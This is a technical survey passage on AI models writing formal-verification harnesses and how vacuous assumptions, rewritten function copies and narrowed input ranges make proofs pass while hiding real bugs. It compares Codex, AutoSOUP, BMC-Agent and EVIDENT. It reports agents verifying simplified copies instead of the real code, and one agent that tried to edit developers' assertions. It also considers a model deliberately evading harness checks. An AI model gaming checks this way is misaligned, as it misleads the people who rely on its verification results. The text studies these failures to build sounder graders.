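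This review could catch an assumption like n ≠ 16, because a reviewer can see that the documentation doesn't exclude 16. But the review depends on the documentation being right, and the campaign has corrected several safety comments in the library.

Neither the review criteria nor Cook and colleagues' account of the campaign mentions a check for vacuity. The automatic report on each run records whether a function has a harness, whether the proof succeeded and which tool produced it. The report measures how much of the library has proofs, but not how many lines of each function those proofs reach.

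Kani has one relevant safeguard, which rejects a contract harness that never calls the function it is meant to verify. According to the design document, Kani makes this check when it compiles the harness, before the solver considers any assumptions. A harness with a contradictory precondition still contains the call, so it passes the check.

Autoharness could close this gap by adding one cover statement after the precondition and another after the call in every contract harness it generates. The committee would still need to compare each contract with the documentation to find a precondition that excluded only 16.

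## Harnesses written by a coding agent: Codex and AutoSOUP

Autoharness leaves preconditions for people to write. A coding agent, meaning an AI model that reads files, runs commands and revises its own work, can write the whole harness, including preconditions and stubs. But it can also write an assumption that makes a proof succeed by excluding the bug. Amusuo and colleagues measured how often this happens in their evaluation of AutoSOUP, their system for writing C harnesses. They compared AutoSOUP with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which was given the same task with much less supervision.

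### Codex with a goal but no procedure

The researchers took 60 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG and restored each one by reversing its fix. This gave them 57 faulty functions, three of which had two vulnerabilities. For each function, they told Codex what the harness was for and listed five criteria. The harness had to compile and verify the intended function, finish within the time limit, reach as much code as possible, neither hide real errors nor report false ones, and be easy to maintain. They gave it no advice on choosing stubs, loop limits or assumptions.

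Codex finished writing harnesses for 56 of the 57 functions, and each took about ten minutes and cost 80 cents. But only 18 harnesses (31.6%) were structurally valid, meaning they compiled and verified the intended function. CBMC completed its run on 40 harnesses, so at least 22 compiled and gave a result about something other than the intended function.

Often this was a copy. When Codex couldn't compile the real source file, or the proof was too large to finish, it tended to write a simpler version of the function and verify that. For `put`, such a copy might look like this:

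```c
int put_model(uint8_t n) {    /* simplified copy */
    if (n < 16) {
        buf[n] = 1;
        return 0;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

This copy doesn't have the original's bug, because its author wrote the comparison correctly. A harness for it can admit all 256 inputs, reach every line and satisfy every cover statement. Checking the assumptions won't reveal the problem, because they are fine.

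*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes the same behavior in AI models that write Kani harnesses. After several failed attempts to compile, a model may invent types or functions to get the code to compile. The paper's tool parses the generated code, compares its definitions with those in the project, and prompts the model to remove any duplicates. With this check, all 294 harnesses in the test compiled within ten attempts. The paper's 100% "success rate" measures only whether the harnesses compile.

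AutoSOUP instead extracts the call graph, a record of which functions call which, and requires the harness to call the target. A check that relies on the function's name could accept a rewritten function also called `put`, and a search for duplicate definitions would miss `put_model`. A grader could run both checks, or it could compile the original source itself and prevent the agent from changing it. Shanmuganathan and colleagues let their agent read the project but write only to a separate directory. They found this necessary because the agent, which used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, had tried to change the developers' assertions and look through earlier commits.

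Codex's harnesses exposed 17 of the 60 vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 43 misses, the harness didn't compile, was invalid or ran out of time or memory. Inaccurate assumptions about the surrounding program caused 14 of the other 18 misses, and a grader would have had no warning of those 14.

### Unreached properties that count as verified

A grader usually has no record of where the bugs are, so it might score a harness by the share of properties that CBMC reports as verified. The table shows how this would have worked here. AutoSOUP ran with a narrow setting, which verifies the source file that contains the function, and a wide setting, which adds the files that define the functions it calls. The first four rows are averages per harness.

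| | Codex | AutoSOUP, narrow | AutoSOUP, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 468.3 | 382.4 | 1,187.2 |
| "Verified" properties | 465.1 (99.3%) | 369.5 (96.6%) | 1,185.3 (99.8%) |
| Lines of code | 132.5 | 126.1 | 418.9 |
| Lines reached | 57.8 (43.6%) | 108.8 (86.3%) | 147.4 (35.2%) |
| Vulnerabilities exposed | 17 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

Codex scored higher than AutoSOUP's narrow setting on verified properties, although its harnesses reached about half as many lines and exposed fewer than half as many vulnerabilities. Its score was higher because CBMC counts a property as verified even when no execution can reach its check, which makes the verification vacuous.

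A harness can therefore score higher by reaching less code. If a function has 100 checks and 10 of them fail when a harness reaches all the code, that harness scores 90%. A second harness that reaches only half of the code, including 5 of the failing checks, scores 95%, and one with contradictory assumptions scores 100%.

Many of the failures that lowered AutoSOUP's score were ones a good harness should produce. All 57 functions contained a known vulnerability, so a result with no failures was wrong unless the function's callers could never trigger the bug. AutoSOUP's narrow setting left an average of 12.9 properties per harness unverified, compared with 3.2 for Codex.

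The obvious fix is to count only properties in code that the harness reaches, which requires a coverage run as well as the proof. The percentage of lines reached is also a poor basis for comparison. The wide setting reached the most lines but has the lowest percentage, because the extra files contain a lot of code that the function never uses. The number of lines reached is a fairer measure for a fixed set of functions, and here it at least separates Codex from both AutoSOUP settings.

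These percentages are ratios of averages, so large functions count for more than small ones. Each method's averages cover only its own successful runs, so the columns may describe different functions. The gap in lines reached is wide enough that these problems probably don't change the ranking. Amusuo and colleagues attribute much of the gap to restrictive assumptions in Codex's harnesses.

### Starting with a loose harness

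AutoSOUP divides the work into small tasks. Ordinary programs choose the next task, an AI model does the parts that require understanding the project, and a conventional tool checks each answer before the system uses it. The main experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex as the model.

AutoSOUP starts by building a harness with few restrictions. Numbers can take any value, pointers point to valid memory with arbitrary contents, and stubs return any value of their type. The harness must compile, call the target and contain no other preconditions. If CBMC finishes within its time and memory limits, AutoSOUP can replace some stubs with real code from neighbouring files.

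Even in this harness, the stubs return only valid pointers, although many C functions return a null pointer when they fail. This restriction keeps the formula smaller, but verification may miss a caller that doesn't check for null.

In the second stage, AutoSOUP tries to reach more code and expose more failures. It runs CBMC's coverage check and uses the model to find out why each missed property is unreachable. A loop limit may be too low, a build setting may be wrong, or a stub may leave out a change that the real function makes to memory. AutoSOUP accepts a repair only if it reaches the intended code without lowering coverage elsewhere.

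AutoSOUP also addresses the main weakness of the method that Amusuo and colleagues had tested with human authors by raising loop limits where reaching every line isn't enough. For a loop that writes to a ten-element array, the model should set the limit to 11 passes, since the eleventh is the first that can write outside the array. Other loops keep their low limits if the model classifies further passes as unable to affect a memory access. In a FreeRTOS function that handles DHCP, the protocol that assigns network addresses, AutoSOUP left six of eight loops at the default of 2. This saves a great deal of computation, but the proof leaves out longer executions because an AI model classified them as irrelevant.

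### Assumptions inferred from counterexamples

By this point the harness is deliberately too loose. On average it has 580 properties, and 167 of them (29%) fail. (The paper's text says 71% fail, but according to its table, 71% is the share that CBMC verified.) In the last stage, AutoSOUP takes each failure in turn and asks the model for a precondition that removes it.

The model works backward from the failed check. In the record-writing loop that Amusuo and colleagues use as their example, the array `dst` has ten elements:

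```c
for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)    /* should be i < n */
    dst[i] = handle_record(i);
```

The check on the write requires `i` to be below 10. Since `i` goes up to and including `n`, `n` must be below 10 too. The value of `n` comes from a stub, so the precondition belongs on the stub, which must return a number below 10.

The paper's walk-through of this example mistakenly gives the precondition n ≤ 10, which still lets the loop write to `dst[10]`. AutoSOUP would reject this precondition because CBMC would report the failure again.

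An assumption that is too strong is harder to catch. CBMC also reports success if the harness assumes that n < 5, that n = 0, or that n is both above and below 10. The loop between model and checker therefore corrects assumptions that are too weak but encourages ones that are too strong. It also runs many times per harness, even if several of the 167 failures have the same cause.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise says of its own system that the disappearance of a counterexample is not informative by itself, because the formula doesn't include the callers.

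### A guard against lost coverage

AutoSOUP's first defence is to reject a precondition if it lowers coverage or the number of checked properties. The line with the failed check must also stay reachable. Applied to the faulty `put`, where CBMC reports the bad write at n = 16, the rule gives these results:

| Proposed assumption | Removes the failure | Statements reached | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
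| n < 16 and n > 16 | yes | 0 of 4 | reject |
| n = 0 | yes | 3 of 4 | reject |
| n < 16 | yes | 3 of 4 | reject |
| n ≠ 16 | yes | 4 of 4 | accept |

The rule prevents full vacuity and rejects any assumption that makes a line unreachable. Codex had no such rule, which helps explain why its harnesses reached so little of the code. But the one proposed assumption that the rule accepts is n ≠ 16, which coverage reports can't detect, so AutoSOUP still has to check whether any caller passes 16.

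The published averages suggest that the rule may not work perfectly. During the last stage, the lines reached fell from 139.6 to 115.8 per harness, and the number of properties fell from 580 to 539. The amount of code under verification also fell, although this stage isn't supposed to change it. Perhaps some harnesses never completed the last stage, so the averages cover different sets, but Amusuo and colleagues don't explain the drop.

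### Checking assumptions at the call sites

The second defence is to compare each precondition with the rest of the program. AutoSOUP finds every call to the function or, if the precondition restricts a stub, the real function that the stub replaces. The model then reads the code leading up to each call and decides whether that code guarantees the precondition.

Suppose the precondition for `put` is n ≠ 16. If every caller first checks that n is below 16, the precondition stays. If one caller passes on any byte it receives, AutoSOUP reports a memory error. A precondition of n < 16 would be stronger than necessary. A caller that can send 200 but never 16 would violate it without causing a bad write, so the model would weaken the precondition and check again.

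This check found a previously unknown bug in RIOT's code for CoAP, a web protocol for small devices. The code copies parts of a web address into a fixed-size buffer, and CBMC reported that the copy could write past the end. The model proposed limiting the length of the input, then traced the input back to `nanocoap_sock_post`, a public function that applications call with an address of their choice. No code on that path limited the length, so AutoSOUP reported the bug.

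AutoSOUP keeps a precondition in the harness even when it finds a caller that violates the precondition, and it lists the violation separately. CBMC can therefore verify the finished harness even though AutoSOUP has found a real bug. A grader who reran only the harness would pass the faulty function, so the list of violated preconditions has to be part of the grade.

The call-site check also has weaknesses. An AI model judges the call sites by reading code, so it can overlook a path. The list of callers comes from static analysis, which may miss indirect calls, where the program chooses the function while it runs. A function may also have no callers. The published algorithm loops through the call sites looking for one that breaks the precondition, so if there are no call sites, it accepts any precondition and the check is vacuous. This could easily happen with a function that an AI model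 has written as a test exercise. The grader would then have to specify which inputs the function must accept.

### What AutoSOUP found and missed

With the narrow setting, AutoSOUP produced structurally valid harnesses for 93% of the functions and exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities. Seeker, an existing verification tool that doesn't use a coding agent, exposed 25.

Inaccurate assumptions explain two of AutoSOUP's 20 misses and 14 of Codex's. In another six of its misses, AutoSOUP found the dangerous statement and inferred a precondition, but judged that callers always met it. Amusuo and colleagues class these six vulnerabilities as unexploitable, and excluding them raises AutoSOUP's detection rate to 74% (40 of 54). That rate may be too high, because some of the six are harmless only under the default configuration, which a user could change.

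Four misses came from harnesses that failed to compile or ran out of resources, and four from including too little code or setting a loop limit too low. The remaining four came from limitations in CBMC. It could not model the timer that one bug depended on, or the custom function for releasing memory involved in another, a memory leak. The other two bugs wrote past the end of a field inside a larger structure. CBMC reports a write only if it leaves the whole structure, so it doesn't detect one that overwrites a neighbouring field. No change to the assumptions would have exposed these two bugs, because the property being checked was too weak.

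The wide setting exposed 39 vulnerabilities. It eliminated the misses caused by inaccurate assumptions and by including too little code, but it had more problems with loop limits, resources and CBMC's treatment of structures. It also required about six hours and $5.90 per harness, compared with just over two hours and $3 for the narrow setting.

At that rate, harnesses for 100 functions would cost about $300 and take 216 hours of machine time, which a grader could spread over several computers. Codex was much cheaper, but most of its harnesses were unusable. AutoSOUP's results also depend on the model. It completed 78% of 37 harnesses with GLM-5 and 49% with MiniMax M2.5, both open-weight models.

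AutoSOUP also reported 63 possible new errors with the narrow setting and 99 with the wide one. The researchers reviewed some of these and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger: nine in Contiki-NG, six in RIOT and five in Zephyr. Developers have fixed five of them. The paper doesn't give the number of reports reviewed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The researchers compared AutoSOUP's harnesses for 20 FreeRTOS functions with those written by the project's engineers. AutoSOUP used 141 preconditions on variables and the engineers used 108, mostly simple ones such as a minimum length or a non-null pointer. Both harnesses for a function that reads TCP options assumed that the packet contained complete Ethernet, IP and TCP headers.

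The researchers treat this match as a success, but an assumption of the same kind had hidden a known vulnerability in FreeRTOS's own harnesses. The assumption is reasonable here because FreeRTOS checks the packet's length in the caller before it reads the options. The agreement between an expert and a machine adds little further support, since both harnesses would still succeed if someone removed the length check.

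### AProver and the replay of counterexamples

AProver, a suite of verification agents for AI-written code, does more to check failures. Its first agent, BMC-Agent, which is the system Sun and colleagues describe, infers a contract for each function and checks the function with CBMC or Kani. It uses the contracts as stubs for some called functions and includes the real code of the others.

When the model checker finds a counterexample, BMC-Agent first replaces the stubs with the real functions and tries the same inputs again. This removes failures that depended on a stub returning an impossible value. It then uses the solver to check whether callers can supply those inputs, one call at a time. Next, an AI model writes a program that calls the code from the highest available entry point, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. If the program crashes inside or after the target function, BMC-Agent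 has reproduced the failure. Finally, in another review, an AI model judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system.

According to AProver's project page, every counterexample goes through a replay before it counts. According to its README, however, replay is off by default in the basic mode, and some of the categories for confirmed bugs don't require it.

Sun and colleagues tested BMC-Agent on 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI assistance. It reported 43 possible bugs, and a review of the source code confirmed 21 of them. On a set of 47 functions, removing the replay step reduced confirmed bugs from 11 to 7. On average, checking a function took 85 seconds and cost an estimated 15 cents.

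If replay or a caller check rejects a counterexample, BMC-Agent may add a precondition to exclude it, just as AutoSOUP does. Its guard uses the solver to check the new condition at the known call sites. For the assumption n ≠ 16, the check could work like this:

```c
int put(uint8_t n) {              /* stands in for the real put */
    __CPROVER_assert(n != 16, "caller respects the assumption");
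    return nondet_int();
}

void check_caller(void) {
    store_reading(nondet_uint8());    /* a real caller of put */
}
```

The assumption has become an assertion, so if `store_reading` can pass 16 to `put`, CBMC finds an input that makes it do so. This check is more reliable than asking a model to read the caller, but it covers only the callers the tool has found. In the VibeOS test, the guard rejected 95 proposals over 611 rounds of refinement.

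### Testing the proofs that succeed

Replay can't test a successful proof, because there is no counterexample to replay. An over-constrained harness therefore bypasses the most thorough part of BMC-Agent's procedure. If the agent's first contract for `put` already assumes n ≠ 16, CBMC reports no failure and there is no new precondition for the guard to check.

BMC-Agent has a few checks on successful results. If CBMC succeeds without checking any property, the tool records the result as inconclusive, but this doesn't catch contradictory assumptions. Sun and colleagues say that an `assert(0)` probe can establish whether a new precondition still allows any input. The README describes two more safeguards. By default, the tool generates each contract twice and flags disagreements, which helps unless both versions contain the same mistake. A last phase, off by default, checks coverage and tests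 whether the contract detects deliberate changes to the code. This phase comes closest to testing a successful proof, but the developers list its use at scale as partial or planned.

On a benchmark of programs with known errors, BMC-Agent with CBMC found the error in 25 of 36 faulty programs, gave no answer for the other 11 and declared none safe. This is weak, indirect evidence about the assumptions that the agent writes itself, because these programs came with harnesses. Sun and colleagues also present successful proofs for functions in OpenSSL and libxml2 as positive evidence about that code. They say that each result depends on the inferred contract, but they don't report how much of each function the proofs reached.

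Another result in the README shows that a count of successes can depend heavily on restrictions. The developers applied BMC-Agent to a C program of about 1,100 lines that trains the language model GPT-2. At first it verified 4 of the 30 functions. After several changes, including a limit of 4 on dimensions such as the batch size and sequence length, it verified 22. The developers disclose the limit, but a grade based only on the count would make the increase look like a large improvement in the same proof.

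Whenever CBMC reports that a program is safe, the tool built by Shanmuganathan and colleagues checks that at least one execution reaches the end of the harness, and rejects the result if none does. This works like a cover statement on the last line, so it catches contradictory assumptions in the harness or in a stub that every execution calls.

Their tool also checks every restriction on a stub against the real function. The helper in their example should turn any 16-bit integer into a number from 0 to 10, but it returns −10 for −32,768. The agent's first stub could return any 16-bit integer, and CBMC raised a false alarm in which it returned −67. The agent then limited the range to −10 to 10, and CBMC raised another in which the stub returned −4. The third version allowed only −10 and the numbers from 0 to 10, but it still caused a false alarm because the stub could return −10 for an input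 of 0. The fourth allowed −10 only for an input of −32,768. CBMC then found the real bug, and the tool reproduced it by running the program.

A less careful agent might have gone directly from the second version to "0 to 10", which removes all the false alarms but also hides the bug. The tool would have rejected that stub. It writes a small program that calls the real helper with every possible input and asserts the proposed restriction, and CBMC would have found the counterexample at −32,768.

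So far the evidence for this approach is limited. The researchers tested it on three historical bugs in curl and libuv, and it exposed all three. After the bugs were fixed, CBMC proved the libuv function safe but gave no verdict on the two from curl. The tool also compares only stubs with real code. Under its instructions, the agent may assume whatever real callers guarantee, and must keep inputs small so that loops stay within their limits. If the agent chooses a maximum input length of 8 and the bug needs 9, executions still reach the end of the harness and every stub still matches the real function, so the tool accepts the proof.

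## Fixing the input range and checking the harness: EVIDENT

AutoSOUP lets an AI model choose a precondition and then checks whether any caller breaks it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system in which an AI model writes the harness but doesn't choose the range of any numeric input. Each input can take any value of its type, and three automatic checks test whether the harness narrows that range afterwards or fails to run the relevant code.

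EVIDENT sorts bug warnings about Android's kernel drivers, the code that lets the operating system use hardware such as an audio chip. The warnings come from tools that trace data from an untrusted source, such as an app, to a statement, called the sink, where it might cause an error. Most are false alarms, and several research groups have built systems that use an AI model to dismiss them.

Dismissing a warning takes more evidence than confirming one. A single execution that causes the error is enough to confirm the bug, but a dismissal, like a successful proof, is correct only if no execution can cause the error.

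### An analyser that overestimates

EVIDENT uses Eva, an analyser in the Frama-C toolkit for C programs, to make the decision. For each point in the program, Eva computes a set that contains every value a variable can have there, after any number of loop iterations. The set may also contain values the variable can't have. A bounded model checker instead searches exact executions up to a loop limit.

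*The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs 100 times and sometimes sets `y` to twice the loop counter. Afterwards `y` must be an even number from 0 to 200, but by default Eva reports an even number from 0 to 256. If the program then used `y` as an index into an array of 220 elements, Eva would raise a false alarm.

In return, an operation without an alarm is guaranteed not to cause a run-time error, according to Frama-C's *Eva, an Evolved Value Analysis*. Analysers with this property are called sound.

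The guarantee still depends on the state in which the analysis starts. In another example from Bühler and colleagues, one function sets a flag to 1 and a second function does its work only if the flag is set. A harness for the second function alone may leave the flag at 0. Although Eva is a sound analyser, it then ignores all the code that depends on the flag and misses any error there.

### A negative number that passes an upper limit

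The bug that Li and colleagues use as their main example is in an audio driver. In simplified form, the driver does this:

```c
int items[16];

int put_cfg(long *value) {      /* value comes from the user */
    if (value[0] > 16)
        return -1;              /* error */
    int n = value[0];           /* 64 bits become 32 */
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = value[i];
    return 0;
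}
```

The test limits `value[0]` to 16 or below, but `value[0]` is a signed 64-bit integer and `n` has only 32 bits, so the assignment drops the upper half of the number and `n` can exceed 16. For example, a user can send −4,294,967,279, which is −(2³² − 17). It passes the test because it is below 16, but its lowest 32 bits represent 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one element past the end of the array.

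About a quarter of all 64-bit values trigger the bug, because half are negative and almost half of those have lowest 32 bits that represent a number above 16. Even so, an earlier AI-based filter and the people who reviewed the warnings all overlooked it. Ahire's patch to the driver, *asoc*, fixed the bug by also rejecting values below 0.

A plausible harness for this function could hide the bug with one line:

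```c
value[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
```

`Frama_C_interval` gives Eva any integer between two limits. An AI model might choose 0 to 16 because the test in the driver suggests that range, but the harness would assume what the test is supposed to ensure. Eva would find no error, so the warning would disappear.

As with the assumption n < 16 for `put`, an unreached error return would be a sign of the problem. With a range from −1,000 to 1,000, the error return would be reached but the check would still miss the bug, because numbers that small keep their value when converted to 32-bit integers.

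If `value[0]` can be any 64-bit integer, the value in the unpatched driver lies between −2⁶³ and 16 after the test. The assignment then drops the upper half, so `n` can be any 32-bit integer. As a result, `i` can reach 16, and Eva raises an alarm at the write. In the patched driver, the value lies between 0 and 16 after the test, as does `n`, so the write is safe.

### Objects from the model, ranges from the types

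The reasoning so far doesn't require an AI model. The hard part is running the driver outside the kernel. The kernel's sound framework calls the driver's function through a pointer stored in a control object, and the function reads its settings from a second object that the control object points to. A harness has to create both objects with the right types and connect them.

The model does this work, and it can look up definitions in the kernel source. It also decides where execution should start. Each warning lists a chain of calls from the kernel's outer interface down to the function with the sink, and the harness can start at any function in the chain. Starting earlier runs more of the real framework but requires more kernel state. Starting later is easier to set up but skips any checks that the callers make. Skipping those checks can leave a false alarm in place but can't hide a bug.

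With the real function's two arguments, a harness for the audio driver might look like this:

```c
mc.shift = abstract_value(mc.shift);
kctl.private_value = (unsigned long)&mc;
for (int i = 0; i < 128; i++)
    u.value.integer.value[i] =
        abstract_value(u.value.integer.value[i]);

put_cfg(&kctl, &u);
```

The second line connects two objects. The model may freely write such connections and text strings, and choose callback functions, but it must use `abstract_value` for indices, lengths, flags and other numeric inputs. `abstract_value` stands for every value of the variable's C type, much as `kani::any()` does in Rust. The 128 in the loop is the size of the array and doesn't limit the values in it.

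Asking the model for "the full range" would be riskier than using `abstract_value`, which gets the type from the compiler. The model would first have to identify the type itself, and in kernel code the type is often several definitions deep. In the audio driver, a model that mistook `value[0]` for a 32-bit integer could allow all 4.3 billion 32-bit values and still hide the bug, because every value that triggers it is outside that range. `Frama_C_interval` returns a 32-bit integer on this platform, and 64-bit values need a separate function.

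EVIDENT also stops the model from zeroing or copying an entire object. Either shortcut could fix the value of a field that the model never examined, like the flag in the Eva example. If the model leaves a field unset instead, Eva can report that the program reads an uninitialised value, and the model can correct the harness.

EVIDENT supplies the rest of the program by combining the harness with the driver's source code, prepared with the kernel's build settings, and adding stubs for selected kernel functions. It also tells the model not to redefine existing functions, because doing so made many of Codex's harnesses useless.

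Build settings can determine whether the code behind a warning ever runs. In one case, the suspicious code runs only if a helper function returns true, and the source contains two versions of that helper. The settings select the version that always returns false, so Eva can rule out the error immediately. An AI model reading the source may not identify which version applies.

In another case, a driver copies entries into two arrays, and the user chooses how many. One named constant limits that number and another sets the size of the arrays. Both equal 18. In an earlier system, where the model decides whether to keep an alarm, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini identified the need to compare the two constants but never looked up their values, and it kept the false alarm. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to build the objects, and Eva compared the values and found no error.

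### Three harnesses that the checks rejected

Even if every input starts with its full range, the model can restrict it before the driver runs. This happened in a harness for a function that sets audio routes. Simplified, it read:

```c
index = abstract_value(index);
if (index >= MAX_CHANNELS)
    return 0;
route_put(index);
```

The early return has the same effect as an assume statement and discards the out-of-range values that the warning was about. EVIDENT's input-range check has two parts. The first inspects the harness for numeric inputs that don't use `abstract_value`, and this harness passes it. The second compares the values that Eva computes as possible just after the input is created with those that remain just before the call. The early return has removed the large values by then, so the check fails. A similar test inside the driver would be acceptable, because it comes after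 the second measurement and is part of the real program.

This comparison can miss a gap in the middle of a range. Suppose a harness for `put` returned early when `n` was 16. Eva represents a large set of numbers mainly by its minimum and maximum, so it would probably record `n` as 0 to 255 both before and after the early return. This imprecision, which also causes false alarms, would keep 16 among the values Eva analyzes in `put`, so Eva would still report the bad write despite the mistake in the harness.

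A harness can also keep every input value and still fail to test anything. For one driver, the model created a structure with a single field, `shift`. In the real structure other fields come first, so the driver accessed `shift` beyond the end of the model's smaller object. Eva reported this invalid access, which every execution would make, and stopped there. Bühler and colleagues explain that Eva raises no alarms after an error that is certain to occur, because the program never gets past it.

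Eva therefore raised no alarm at the sink, which would have looked like a reason to dismiss the warning. This is also vacuous verification, but the cause is a badly built object rather than contradictory assumptions. EVIDENT's sink-reachability check rejects a harness if Eva never reaches the sink, and an error at the sink counts as reaching it.

This check is weaker than a satisfied cover statement, because Eva may only have failed to rule the line out. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a number starts at 50, and each pass of a loop adds half the remaining distance to 100, rounded down. The number gets stuck at 99 and the loop never ends, yet Eva still reports possible values for the line after it. The check therefore catches a harness only if Eva can prove that nothing reaches the sink.

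The third faulty harness reached the sink by the wrong route. The driver communicates with a device through a transfer function if one is available and otherwise uses a fallback. According to the warning, the dangerous data passed through the transfer function, but the model had set that function's pointer to null. Execution took the fallback and still reached the sink, so the harness passed the first two checks.

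EVIDENT's path-reachability check looks for gaps in the reported path, where Eva can't reach one step but can reach a later one. If Eva can't reach any of the later steps either, the driver may have returned, which isn't necessarily a fault in the harness. The check doesn't establish that any one execution visits all the steps in order, or that data flows from one to the next.

When a check fails, EVIDENT sends the details to the model, which can revise the harness a limited number of times. If no version passes, EVIDENT leaves the warning for a person to examine.

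### Results with and without each restriction

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 real warnings, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. All four versions in the table used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran each version three times per warning and used the majority result.

| Input ranges set by | Harness checks | Decision made by | Bugs hidden (of 40) | False alarms removed (of 160) |
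|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | no | Eva | 9 | 116 |
| C types | no | Eva | 1 | 99 |
| C types | yes | Eva | 0 | 102 |
| C types | yes | AI model | 4 | 98 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence in the study. When the model chose the ranges, EVIDENT hid nine bugs, eight of them because a range was too narrow. With full ranges, it exposed those eight and hid no additional bugs. If the change in ranges had made no difference, all eight results would have changed in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

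Narrow ranges also removed the most false alarms. The first version classified 147 of the 200 warnings correctly (73.5%), compared with 142 (71%) for the complete system, so it ranks higher on accuracy even though it hid nine bugs.

The table contains less evidence for the three checks, since they kept only one real bug from being dismissed. This probably wasn't chance, because the checks also caught the mistake when the researchers applied them to the second version's harnesses. Tests with three weaker models add some support. In six cases involving confirmed bugs, those models never produced an acceptable harness: two harnesses narrowed an input, three didn't reach the sink, and one skipped a step. EVIDENT left all six warnings for a person to review, though the researchers don't report how many Eva would otherwise have dismissed.

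For the last row, the researchers kept the harnesses and Eva's results from the complete system and had GPT-5.5 make the final decision. It dismissed four confirmed bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it got C's integer handling wrong, and in the fourth it classified the operation as safe despite Eva's alarm. It also removed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did alone.

### The price in false alarms

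Methods that let an AI model make the decision removed more false alarms. Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, and with Codex, which could search the kernel source by itself. All three used GPT-5.5.

| Method | Bugs hidden (of 40) | False alarms removed (of 160) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 0 | 102 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 14 | 127 | 76.5% |
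| Codex | 18 | 124 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 11 | 123 | 76.0% |

EVIDENT left 21 to 25 more false alarms for people to review than the other methods did, but it also kept 11 to 18 more real bugs. That is between one and two extra false alarms per extra bug, which is worthwhile if a missed bug could let an attacker into a phone. Its users would still have to examine 98 of the 200 warnings.

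When told to be careful, Codex dismissed seven fewer bugs and only one fewer false alarm. But it still dismissed 11 of the 40 bugs (28%), even though the instructions allowed it to keep a warning whenever it was unsure.

Full input ranges account for only some of the 58 false alarms that EVIDENT failed to remove. Some of these alarms had several causes. In 22 cases the code contained the necessary safety check, but Eva wasn't precise enough to prove that it worked. In 21, a stub left out something that the real function guaranteed, and in four the model had built an object incorrectly. Only nine involved inputs that a caller would have rejected. Better stubs and a more precise analyser could remove many of these alarms without restricting any input.

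With weaker models, EVIDENT removed fewer false alarms but still hid no confirmed bugs. It removed 98 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. Much of the difference came from harnesses that never passed the checks or otherwise gave no usable result. These left one warning unresolved with GPT-5.5 and 47 with GPT-5.4 mini. Each attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about 50 cents, and the analysis took about ten minutes per warning.

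### How far to trust zero out of 40

Even with a perfect score on 40 bugs, EVIDENT's true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. If it hid 7% of all such bugs, it would still hide none in a sample of 40 independent ones about 5% of the time.

This calculation generously treats the bugs as independent. The same detector found 39 of them, all in two groups of drivers, so many may involve similar code. Testing four AI models on the same 40 bugs doesn't amount to 160 separate trials either. The researchers also counted the majority result of three runs, so EVIDENT could have hidden a bug in one run and still received credit for keeping it. Someone who ran it once per warning might see a worse result.

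The researchers also developed the three harness checks for the same 200 warnings. They used a different AI model for this and made no changes before the main test, which reduces the risk of fitting the checks to particular harnesses. But with other drivers, models might make mistakes that never came up in this set.

There are some mistakes that the checks would miss. The input-range check examines each input separately, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover relations between inputs. Suppose a driver copies `len` bytes into a buffer with room for `cap` bytes, and the harness contains this line before the call:

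```c
if (len > cap) return 0;
```

Both variables can still take every value of their type, so the check passes. But the harness has excluded every execution in which the copy overflows the buffer. Eva can track some relations between variables, and if it tracked this one, it would find no error.

A badly built object could cause a similar problem inside the driver. When Eva finds a possible but not certain error, it reports the error and continues as if it didn't happen. Suppose the model creates a table of 10 entries where the real one has 100, and the driver reads entry `i` of the table before writing to element `i` of a 16-element array. Eva would raise an alarm at the table read, continue with `i` below 10, and find the write safe. In the real program, `i` could be 50. The harness would pass all three checks, because the input had its full range before the call and Eva reached every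 step. The only sign of the problem would be the alarm at the table read, and EVIDENT bases its decision on alarms connected to the reported error.

Li and colleagues also assume that the model tries to follow its instructions and does not deliberately get around the checks, so the test measured protection only against unintentional mistakes. A model could write the comparison of `len` and `cap` on purpose to make a warning disappear.

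### From sorting warnings to grading code

EVIDENT has not been tried as a grader, so any conclusion about using it for grading is an inference from this test. The rule about input ranges should carry over most easily, since it depends only on the types in the code. A grader could let an AI model build the objects a function needs while a tool sets every number. This would extend the method to many functions that autoharness has to skip because they take pointers.

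The other two checks need a warning that names a suspicious statement and the path to it. A grader usually has neither, unless it has planted a defect whose error should occur at a known place. It could still require the harness to reach every statement to be checked, although that wouldn't show whether the data had arrived by the right path.

When EVIDENT fails to dismiss a false alarm, somebody spends time reading safe code, but a grader that treated every alarm as a failure would mark correct code as wrong. With GPT-5.5, Eva still reported a possible error in 57 of the 160 safe cases, or 36%. These cases had already proved difficult for another tool, so the rate for ordinary code may be lower. A grader would have to measure that rate on programs known to be correct before deducting marks for an alarm.

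## Who should write the harness when the result is a grade

A grader can get a harness from a human expert, its own tools, or the model under test (the AI model that wrote the code). Each has information or independence that the others lack, but all three have produced documented errors.

### Experts and the price of their knowledge

An expert can find out what callers actually send, even when the code doesn't show it. Intel's TDX Module, firmware that isolates virtual machines from the computer hosting them, has a 430-page specification that states in ordinary language what must be true before and after each function runs. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware* (Wildberger, 2026) reports that creating the verification tasks for 22 of the module's 109 interface functions took several months.

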